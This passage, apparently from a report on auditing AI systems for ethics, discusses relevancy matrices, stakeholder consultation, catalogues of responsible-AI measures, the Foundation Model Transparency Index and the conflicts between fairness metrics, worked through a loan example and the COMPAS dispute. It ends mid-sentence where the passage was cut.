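The auditor asks how much a poor score on each metric could threaten each interest. The answers form a grid called the relevancy matrix. Brown and colleagues fill in a small one for the essay program, with two metrics and two of the students' interests, privacy and non-discrimination.

Societal bias gets a low relevance rating for privacy, because a program can favour richer students without exposing anyone's data, but a high rating for non-discrimination. Whether students understand and agree to how their data is used gets a high rating for privacy. Transparency of data use gets a medium rating for non-discrimination, because the vendor might use the essays to update the program, which could compound a bias.

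The paper gives no metric scores for this example, so these are invented. Suppose the program marks essays by students from poor families half a grade lower than teachers do, but matches the teachers for everyone else. Suppose also that the vendor keeps all the essays for training without telling anyone. Both metrics would then get a low score, meaning poor performance.

| Student's interest | Metric | Metric score (invented) | Relevance (Brown and colleagues) |
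|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Societal bias | Low | Low |
| Privacy | Transparency of data use and collection | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | Societal bias | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | Transparency of data use and collection | Low | Medium |

Each row gives a pair, the metric score followed by its relevance. A (low, high) pair flags a problem, and here there is one for each interest. The bias score is just as bad in the first row, but it isn't flagged there because bias poses little threat to privacy. If the vendor starts telling students clearly what happens to their essays, the transparency score rises and the privacy flag disappears, with no need to reconsider the relevance column.

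Different readers would use the table differently. A regulator looks only for (low, high) pairs among the interests it has authority over, so a regulator that handles discrimination but not data protection would see only one flag. The vendor's risk manager needs a detailed explanation of both flags to work out how to reduce the risk. A parent might object to the program because of either flag, or even because of the (low, medium) pair. Brown and colleagues think that, for a general ethical assessment, poor performance on almost any metric important to the reader's concerns is a reason to reject or protest against an algorithm.

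### What a full matrix would take

The example has four cells. A full audit with thirteen metrics and twenty interests would have 13 × 20 = 260, and in a detailed audit Brown and colleagues want a written justification for each. At fifteen minutes per cell, this would take 65 hours, before anyone tests the algorithm. Twenty interests is a reasonable number, since the essay program has seven kinds of stakeholder and three interests for each would make 21. Treating students from poor families as a separate group with three interests would add another 39 cells.

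Dismissing whole columns as obviously irrelevant would save an auditor time, but it would weaken the matrix's main advantage, which is making the auditor think about each person's interests. Reusing relevance judgements for similar programs seems a better way to save effort, but it would work only if different auditors filled in the matrix in roughly the same way, and the paper reports no test of that. Brown and colleagues call their proposal a sketch that needs further development before anyone can implement it. Three years later, *Ethics-based AI auditing*, a literature review by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), still found no standardised methods for putting ethical principles into practice in audits.

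The VCIO scheme starts from values and has the graded answers that this instrument lacks, but it usually produces a single grade for everyone. Brown and colleagues start from people's interests, so the same transparency score can matter greatly to a student and hardly at all to the vendor. The two schemes overlap, because both cover privacy and non-discrimination, which one treats as values and the other as interests. Auditors could probably combine them by using VCIO observables as rubrics for some of the thirteen metrics. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) also start from values in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*. They arrange the values in a circle that shows the tensions between them, and open the discussion to a wide range of stakeholders.

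### How the group worked with clients

The group's later paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), describes what they learned from four years of advising clients and assessing their systems. It does not mention the relevancy matrix. They still start with stakeholders, but then they list possible harms and rank them. The list comes from research papers, news reports and conversations with users, developers and support staff. To rank a harm, they multiply its magnitude by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest alternative without AI.

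Multiplying the severity of a harm by its probability gives an expected risk, but it leaves out who bears the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly failing an essay counts as 8 on a ten-point scale of harm. If the program does this to 2 percent of students, its expected risk is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. If teachers do it to 3 percent, theirs is 0.24, so the program looks better. Hasan and colleagues would still count the harm as significant if a self-driving car hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do but its victims were disproportionately people of colour.

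The assessors use the ranking of harms to choose metrics. In hiring, a high rate of wrongful rejections blocks qualified people, and a much higher rate for people of colour would be especially worrying, so the assessors would test for both. After agreeing the tests with the client, they do not change the scope, and they fix the test data before testing begins. This keeps part of the independence advocated in the 2021 paper. People's interests determine what the assessors measure but should not influence the measurement itself. The assessors then use the test results to produce the final ranking.

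This procedure is more practical than filling in 260 cells, and it accounts for benefits, which the 2021 definition leaves out. But there is little evidence that it works. Client confidentiality prevented the group from publishing any real case, and the paper is based on the group's work for BABL AI, which sells such assessments. The group classes this work as assessment rather than auditing because the assessors advise the client. Davidovic later worked with Lam and colleagues on audits against fixed, public criteria.

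### Asking the people affected

The 2021 paper doesn't require the auditor to consult anyone when listing interests or judging relevance. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) had already urged developers to ask whose interests they had "simply assumed, rather than actually consulted". For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in the field across seven countries and found that ethics audits tended to lack robust stakeholder involvement. One exception is the Ethical Matrix, which Cathy O'Neil described in a statement to the US Senate. Her company, ORCAA, adapted it from a tool by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. ORCAA's audits begin by asking "For whom could this fail?" and include direct conversations with stakeholders.

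Consultation can reveal problems that standard scores miss. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), members of the public examined a ranking model's results for "famous doctor" and found that they leaned towards biographies of European men, even though the model did well on the usual metrics. However, users have learned to look for certain kinds of harm and miss others, according to the same study.

Consultation may also add people to the list of stakeholders. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked 16 queer people at an AI conference workshop to examine four types of system. One was a pipeline in which low-paid workers label hateful posts to train a moderation model. Participants worried about the psychological harm to queer workers who read abuse of people like themselves all day. Brown and colleagues define stakeholders by the use of an algorithm, so an auditor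 who follows their definition could easily leave out the people who help to build it. The workshop allowed only 30 minutes for the analysis. Its organisers did not compare the results with those of an ordinary audit, and they concede that they can't show the participants found harms a technical audit would have missed.

Two studies of credit scoring went further and let lay people choose the metrics. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 26 people without AI training, who worked with a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Participants picked or invented a fairness metric for each applicant feature that worried them, such as sex or age. None of the 128 resulting pairings used equal approval rates, which specialists favour and which underlie the lender's ratio of 0.84. Most participants used different metrics for different features. Fifteen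 wanted to check whether the model treated applicants differently depending on whether they had given a telephone number, which specialists rarely consider. The software listed each metric's strengths and limitations, which may have steered some choices.

In the second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wrote 47 criteria of their own. Fifteen criteria applied an existing metric unchanged, eight combined several metrics, and six used new formulas for outcomes. The other 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions, and ten of these barred it from using certain information at all. The researchers had not foreseen such bans when they designed their software, so they had to program them by hand during the sessions.

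Brown and colleagues' list covers the telephone complaint under efficiency of data use, which includes irrelevant data. But an auditor working alone might well give that metric low relevance to non-discrimination, and these participants would disagree. They would not always be right about the remedy, because removing sex from the data doesn't prevent a model from inferring it from hobbies or school names, as Hasan and colleagues point out. The participants were also imagining themselves as applicants, and people who had just been refused a loan might choose differently.

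People can often identify who a system disadvantages without understanding the fairness metrics. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four fairness metrics for a system that suggests vacancies. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. Yet the median score on a later test of how the metrics and the dashboard worked was only 43 percent. Time spent on the task predicted success at naming the group, but test scores did not. Participants who felt they understood the dashboard tended to be already familiar with such metrics, and their confidence was only weakly related to their test scores.

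A real audit would probably be harder, because the dashboard made the worst-off groups easy to see and the data were synthetic. The results still support asking affected people what is at stake for them and how much it matters, and giving them more help and checking their understanding before they choose between formulas. Specialists can also make mistakes with these metrics. Verheyden and colleagues write that a high impact ratio (one group's rate of suggestions divided by that of the most favoured group) indicates unfairness, but by their own definition a ratio below 0.8 should cause concern.

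## Catalogues of metrics and audit questions

Once an auditor knows whose interests are at stake, they must find measures that bear on those interests. Brown and colleagues named thirteen features to examine but gave no rubric for scoring them, and the 2022 VCIO standard lets developers pick their own fairness metrics. A catalogue offers ready-made measures or questions. A good entry defines the measure, lists the data it needs and describes the kind of system it suits, so two auditors who choose the same entry should do the same calculation.

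*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of this kind. Each entry contains the measure's name, the steps for applying it, the ethical principle it belongs to and the part of the system it examines. The entry also records the application area, data type and algorithm type in the paper the measure came from. An auditor of the loan tool could look up "disparate impact" and find how to calculate the ratio that came to 0.84 for the lender's women and men.

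### Eleven yes-or-no metrics for accountability

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers a single value, accountability. Existing collections of metrics mostly covered properties of models, such as accuracy or bias, and included little on who answers for a system's effects. The paper draws on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, and divides accountability into three criteria: responsibility (who answers for each stage of a system's life), auditability (whether records allow others to check what happened) and redressability (whether there is a remedy when something goes wrong).

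| Criterion | Process metrics | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles and responsibilities; governance committee; risk tolerance; staff training; capability assessment | Position descriptions, committee policy, training certificates |
| Auditability | Data provenance; model provenance; system provenance and logging; auditing | Provenance records, automatic logs, audit reports |
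| Redressability | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | Incident records, a way for users to report problems, back-up components |

Xia and colleagues call the procedures in the middle column process metrics and the evidence in the last column product metrics. They add resource metrics for the laws, guidelines and tools that support the procedures. They use "metric" broadly, counting the EU's AI Act as a resource metric and a training certificate as a product metric. The eleven process metrics are the core of the catalogue, and for now an auditor mostly answers them with yes or no.

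The auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation has a governance committee that oversees its AI systems from conception to retirement. Its members should come from fields such as law, ethics and technology, and senior leaders should take part. The evidence is a policy document that sets out the committee's structure, role and procedures. A lender could produce an excellent document even if its committee had never stopped or changed a system.

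Staff training has a similar weakness, which the catalogue partly corrects. Training should cover technical, ethical and legal matters, differ between roles and keep up with the field, but the evidence for it is a certificate. Xia and colleagues recognise that trained staff aren't necessarily competent, so they include a separate metric for capability assessment, which uses exams, practical exercises and scenario analyses. A lender whose employees all hold certificates could therefore get a yes for training but a no for capability.

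System logging is probably the most useful of the eleven to an auditor. The organisation should keep records of the system's versions, the trade-offs its developers made, users' inputs, the system's responses, errors and changes to its settings. If an applicant complains about a rejection in March, the auditor can use these records to find out which version of the loan tool handled the application. The same logs can supply the data for an outcome metric. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't suit such a long list, because a lender might log every error but no changes to the settings, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether that is a yes. Xia and colleagues present the binary scoring as an early step towards a more sophisticated catalogue.

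### The spread of 791 measures across principles

The dataset by Rismani and colleagues is much broader. They looked for measures of eleven ethical principles that an earlier review had found in AI guidelines. They searched two large databases of computing research for papers from 2017 to 2023, followed references to influential papers from as early as 2011, and asked three experts for suggestions. They left out systems with a physical body, such as self-driving cars. After screening 1,618 papers, they kept 257 that proposed or applied a measure and described it fully. Many of these papers contained several measures, for a total of 791.

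In a companion analysis, *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) counted the measures for each principle. The counts add up to slightly more than 791 because 23 measures belong to more than one principle.

| Principle | Measures | Share of all 791 | What most of them examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | The model or its output |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | The model or its output |
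| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | The input data |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | How users interact with the output |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% | How users interact with the output |

The other seven are freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. Sustainability has 17 measures, mostly of energy use and emissions, and the remaining six have about 62 in total, or roughly ten each. One measure of dignity, for instance, is a questionnaire on whether users feel that a system treats them as less than fully human. The measures of dignity, solidarity, and freedom and autonomy all concern people's interaction with a system, so an auditor who has only the model and its test data cannot use them.

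This pattern partly reflects where the researchers looked. They admit that a search of computing research may under-represent measures from policy and the social sciences. Their dataset has almost no measures of responsibility, yet Xia and colleagues compiled a whole catalogue for the closely related value of accountability, using documents and procedures instead of calculations. If a principle has few measures in the dataset, computer scientists have rarely tried to measure it, but auditors may still be able to check it. The search also ended in 2023, so the dataset misses most of the measures developed since then for chatbots and AI agents.

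### Three instruments for assessing a whole system

Some catalogues consist of questions and checks for a complete assessment. Fraunhofer IAIS, the German research institute that later helped write the MISSION KI standard, published one of the most detailed, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), the guideline is over 100 pages long and covers six dimensions of risk: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety, and privacy. For each dimension, the assessor analyses the risks and then looks for suitable actions in four areas: the data, the AI components, their embedding in the rest of the software, and operations.

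For the loan tool, a fairness assessor would examine the model as well as the past applications used to train it, the software that passes its score to a loan officer, and what the lender does after launch. But a team responsible only for the data has to consult all six dimensions to find its tasks, and *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* warns that practitioners may find the catalogue cumbersome. Fraunhofer IAIS reports that its scientists have used the catalogue successfully in pilot assessments with companies.

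capAI is narrower in purpose. It is a procedure for checking whether a system conforms to the EU's AI Act, and it follows the system through its whole life. Xia and colleagues draw on it for several of their own checks, including whether the data are representative, relevant and accurate, and whether the organisation keeps detailed records of its models and schedules regular audits. An assessor would find most of the evidence in the organisation's own records. capAI was based on the proposed Act, and legislators adopted the final version only in 2024, so an auditor who uses it today needs to compare its questions with the law as it now stands.

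Singapore's AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests, so the assessor asks for both documents, for example on who is responsible for the system, and results from running it. Xia and colleagues compared several instruments in 2023 and judged that AI Verify covered accountability but not generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

The Fraunhofer catalogue best suits a developer that wants to look for risks in every part of a product, while capAI best suits one preparing to show compliance with a particular law. Of the three, Xia and colleagues describe only AI Verify as pairing its process checks with technical tests.

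### The OECD's open catalogue

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a public directory to which anyone can submit an entry. It classifies tools as technical (such as software for detecting bias), procedural (such as guidelines and risk management methods) or educational (such as training courses). It also lists metrics, often with their formulas, and use cases in which people describe their experience with a tool. Some entries come from a program that automatically collects popular AI projects from GitHub, a site for sharing code. ChatGPT assigns some of their categories before a review. The OECD removes an entry if nobody updates it for two years.

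The catalogue's front page gives no total, but the OECD added at least 14 entries between 4 and 12 November 2026. One of them, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, calculates each group's approval rate from a spreadsheet and the difference between groups. It would report a gap of 8 percentage points between the lender's approval rates for men and women, and the auditor would have to decide whether that is too much. An October entry links obligations under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect for each, though its early release covers only 14 obligations.

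Other entries have little to do with auditing. Those from June 2026 include Amazon's Nova Premier model, a guide to writing prompts and a tool that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The OECD says its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the same page says neither the OECD nor its members have vetted or endorsed the tools. Perhaps the Secretariat checks only the descriptions, not the tools. Either way, an auditor cannot cite a listing as evidence that a tool works, and popularity on GitHub is not much better evidence.

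### One hundred questions about transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index breaks one value, transparency, into a catalogue of 100 indicators. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score companies that develop foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers a model from its raw materials to its effects on society. Its 34 "upstream" indicators concern what goes into building the model, such as data, computing power and human labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and terms of release. The 36 "downstream" indicators concern how people use the model and what the company does about misuse. Each indicator has a definition, notes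 on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

One upstream indicator is the cost of building the model. IBM earned the point by estimating a total of $10 million, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for the search for good training settings, the final training run, and later training and experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to disclose a cost.

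Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, 1,300 decisions in all. They agreed on 89.4 percent, which is good and slightly better than the 85 percent of earlier editions, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond to their draft scores, which rose by 9.71 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into taking part.

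A company can also earn a point without publishing the information in question. If it trains its model on rented servers, it may not know how much energy they used, but it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that has the figure. Wan and colleagues also generally award the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the company is clear about the contract. This is fair to the company, but anyone who counts the points for energy use will overestimate how many figures are public.

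### How the scores moved

| Edition | Companies scored | Main source of information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, searches for six | 40.69 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same indicators. Scores rose by 6 to 7 points in each of the three domains in 2024, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Much of the gain came from the new method, which had companies submit reports and so prompted them to publish information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before.

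The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team replaced most of the indicators that year. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology changed. In the 2025 edition, nine are unchanged, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new, including questions on synthetic training data, the protocols AI agents use and whistleblower protection.

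Some indicators also became stricter. A company could once get a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training. An evaluation now needs published code and prompts to count as reproducible. Other changes made the task easier, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Stanford University (2025) tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the averages.

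The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 mean would be about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the drop from 58. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. For the rest, the team searched for information by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. Such searches can overlook a lot, which may also have lowered some scores in 2023.

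Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Under the same new questions, Amazon lost only 2 points while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29, and the scores of IBM and Writer rose. Harder questions cannot easily explain such large differences between companies that all submitted reports. Mistral's loss of 37 points is weaker evidence, because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. The ranking within 2025 deserves more confidence than the 17-point fall in the average.

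The scores for individual topics are more informative than the total. On average, companies satisfied 69 percent of the indicators on their acceptable use policies, but only 15 percent of those on the properties of their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. This matters to an auditor because such overlap can inflate a model's test scores. The edition covers models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it does not describe the companies' disclosures about newer models.

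### What a catalogue leaves to the auditor

A search for fairness among the 791 measures returns 367, of which 321 assess the model or its output. An auditor can narrow the list further by application area, but no field in the dataset ranks the remaining measures. Whether to compare selection rates or errors still depends on what the lender means by "not discriminate".

Most entries also lack a criterion for an acceptable result. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit one for only 213 of the 791 measures, and few of the source papers for those 213 discussed suitable thresholds. Most of the criteria concern fairness and require some kind of equality between groups or individuals. Real systems rarely achieve that, so practitioners use their own judgement or rules of thumb, such as requiring a ratio of at least 80 percent. The criteria for transparency can be even less definite. One is that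 good explanations should be sparse, which leaves the auditor to decide how much detail is too much. Rismani and colleagues don't find the missing thresholds surprising, because an acceptable level depends on the application, its users and how much risk people will tolerate.

A measure's inclusion in a catalogue also doesn't show that anyone has validated it. To be included in the dataset, a measure had to be fully described in a peer-reviewed paper, but there didn't have to be evidence that it captures the principle it stands for. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. An auditor can use it to identify a hazard, but not to establish whether anyone read the completions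 or how readers were affected.

Most of the measures also describe a system at a single moment. Apart from a few papers on energy use and emissions, none of the 257 discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there are no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time. The lender can recalculate its ratio of 0.84 every year, but it can't judge whether its progress is typical without a standard series to compare it with.

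## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

Seven definitions of fairness recur in the catalogues an auditor might consult. Often no tool could satisfy all seven, even though they sound compatible. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers met the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

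### One loan tool and two groups

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and an automated tool approves or rejects each of them. Suppose also that the auditor knows who would repay, even among the people the tool rejects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 240 | 96 |
| Would repay, rejected | 60 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 60 | 24 |
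| Would default, rejected | 240 | 256 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

The base rate, here the share of applicants who would repay, is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

### Metrics that compare groups

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means the tool approves them, and G is their group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of applicants in group A whom the tool approves.

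Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A lending tool that approves 300 of 600 applicants in group A (50 percent) and 120 of 400 in group B (30 percent) fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. To check this, an auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. But the metric ignores who would repay, so a lender could satisfy it while choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other.

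Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. In this case, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who would repay that the tool approves:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The rates are 240 of 300 and 96 of 120, both 80 percent, so the tool passes.

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates (FPR), the share of people who would default that the tool approves:

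P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rate is 20 percent (60 of 300) in group A and 8.6 percent (24 of 280) in the other group, so the tool fails equalised odds. A person who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan if they are in group A. Testing for either equal opportunity or equalised odds requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a real lender doesn't know this because it never gave them a loan. An auditor has to estimate those outcomes or find a period when the lender approved people whom the tool would reject.

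Predictive parity requires equal precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of approved applicants who repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Precision is also 80 percent in both groups (240 of 300 and 96 of 120), so the tool passes. A lender can check this from its own records once the loans have been repaid or have defaulted.

Calibration applies to tools that produce a score S. People with the same score should be equally likely to repay whatever their group:

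P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires the score to equal that likelihood, so that 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 repay. Either way, the auditor needs scores and outcomes for enough people at every level. If "approve" and "reject" count as the only two scores, the tool fails. Among rejected applicants, 20 percent would repay in group A and 8.6 percent in group B. (These figures match the false positive rates only because the tool makes as many errors of one kind as of the other in each group.)

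### Metrics that compare individuals

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar results. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give the usual formula in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*:

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × D(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the data on two people, f is the tool's output, D measures how different the people are in relevant respects, and d measures how different their results are. The constant L limits how large d can be relative to D. If L is 1 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A strict cutoff breaks this rule, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it get opposite decisions. The auditor needs every applicant's record and an agreed measure of similarity. Agreeing on that measure is difficult because it means deciding, for instance, whether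 a year in the same job matters as much as a thousand euros of income.

Counterfactual fairness asks whether the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced it in 2017, using Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. For an applicant from group B with data x, the requirement is:

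P(Ŷ[G←A] = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ[G←B] = 1 | X = x, G = B)

The expression G←A means setting the group to A and letting everything that depends on group change with it. If group membership affects where people live and the tool uses postcodes, the applicant would have had a different postcode in group A, and perhaps a different decision. Under some versions, group may influence the decision through certain causes, such as income, but not through others. All versions require a model of what causes what, and the lender's records alone aren't enough to build one.

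| Metric | Group A | Group B | Result | Data needed besides group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50% approved | 30% approved | Fail | Decisions |
| Equal opportunity | TPR 80% | TPR 80% | Pass | Decisions, and outcomes for everyone who would repay |
| Equalised odds | TPR 80%, FPR 20% | TPR 80%, FPR 8.6% | Fail | Decisions and outcomes for everyone |
| Predictive parity | Precision 80% | Precision 80% | Pass | Outcomes for approved applicants |
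| Calibration, with two scores | 80% and 20% repay | 80% and 8.6% repay | Fail | Scores, and outcomes for everyone |
| Individual fairness | – | – | Unknown | Full records and a similarity measure |
| Counterfactual fairness | – | – | Unknown | Full records and a causal model |

### Why precision and error rates pull apart

The lender might hope to repair the failures one by one. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why this can't work for predictive parity and equalised odds together. The proof is short. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN would repay. The tool approves a share of them equal to 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share it wrongly rejects. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) good approvals. For every good approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones, by the definition of precision. Dividing the bad approvals by the (1 − p)N people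 who would default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates. If two groups have equal precision and false negative rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's approvals are all correct or all wrong.

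The lender can choose which equality to give up. If it keeps precision at 80 percent and wants the lower false positive rate of 8.6 percent in both groups, it has to cut group A's true positive rate from 80 to 34 percent, turning away about 137 more people who would repay. It can't raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent instead, because at 80 percent precision that rate reaches only 10.7 percent even if the lender approves everyone in group B who would repay. If the lender gives up equal precision, it can satisfy equalised odds with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, but precision in group B falls to 63 percent.

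Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are strict calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted property, and equal average scores across groups for people who lack it.

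An invented score for the loan example illustrates this. Suppose the tool gives 0.8 to everyone it approves in both groups and 0.2 to everyone it rejects in group A. In group B, it gives 0.2 to 120 of the rejected applicants, including all 24 who would repay, and 0 to the other 160. This score is calibrated, since 80 percent of people with 0.8, 20 percent of those with 0.2 and nobody with 0 would repay. People who would repay average 0.68 in both groups, but people who would default average 0.32 in group A and only 0.14 in group B. By the theorem, no calibrated score can close this gap without opening another. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a loan officer who estimates risks by hand faces the same conflict.

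### The COMPAS dispute

These papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where they mainly informed decisions about pretrial release. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores to criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk. Unlike in the loan example, a positive prediction here is bad for the defendant. A false positive is a defendant labelled higher risk who was not arrested again.

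| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, who were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, and other critics showed that it was well calibrated. Both sides had read the data correctly but disagreed about which measure should be equal across groups. The score could not have satisfied both criteria because the base rates of reoffending differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

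The difference in error rates still matters in practice because it can lead to unequal sentences. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives people with high scores a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time for a high score multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score adds ten months, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who don't. Black defendants' longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

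*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error changes precision but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More fundamentally, arrests are an imperfect measure of offending because many offenders are never caught.

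### The best answer in the VCIO justice table

A related conflict, between demographic parity and equalised odds, affects the best answer on training-data bias in the AI Ethics Impact Group's justice table. That answer combines both metrics with equal opportunity, which adds nothing because it is one of the two conditions of equalised odds.

A group's selection rate is the sum of its good and bad approvals:

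selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting group B's selection rate from group A's then leaves:

difference in selection rates = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must therefore equal FPR. The tool then approves the same share of people who would default as of people who would repay, so its decisions contain no information about repayment. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same for scores, and for any processed version of the data that contains no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome.

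In the loan example, the lender could use a lottery to equalize selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates across the two groups. If it approved a random 40 percent of each group, all three rates would be 40 percent in both groups, but half of its borrowers from group A and 70 percent of those from group B would default. Approving everyone would also equalize the three rates. No tool that predicts repayment better than chance could do so unless the two groups had equal base rates.

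On a more generous reading, a developer has to ensure only whichever of the three suits the use. This would avoid the contradiction, but nothing in the table's wording supports it. On the literal reading, a conscientious assessor would have to mark down every useful tool, so developers could get a better grade by making a tool useless.

### How much room approximate fairness leaves

No real tool has exactly equal rates, so the more practical question is how close it can get. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a limit. Let ε be the gap in selection rates between the groups, and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group:

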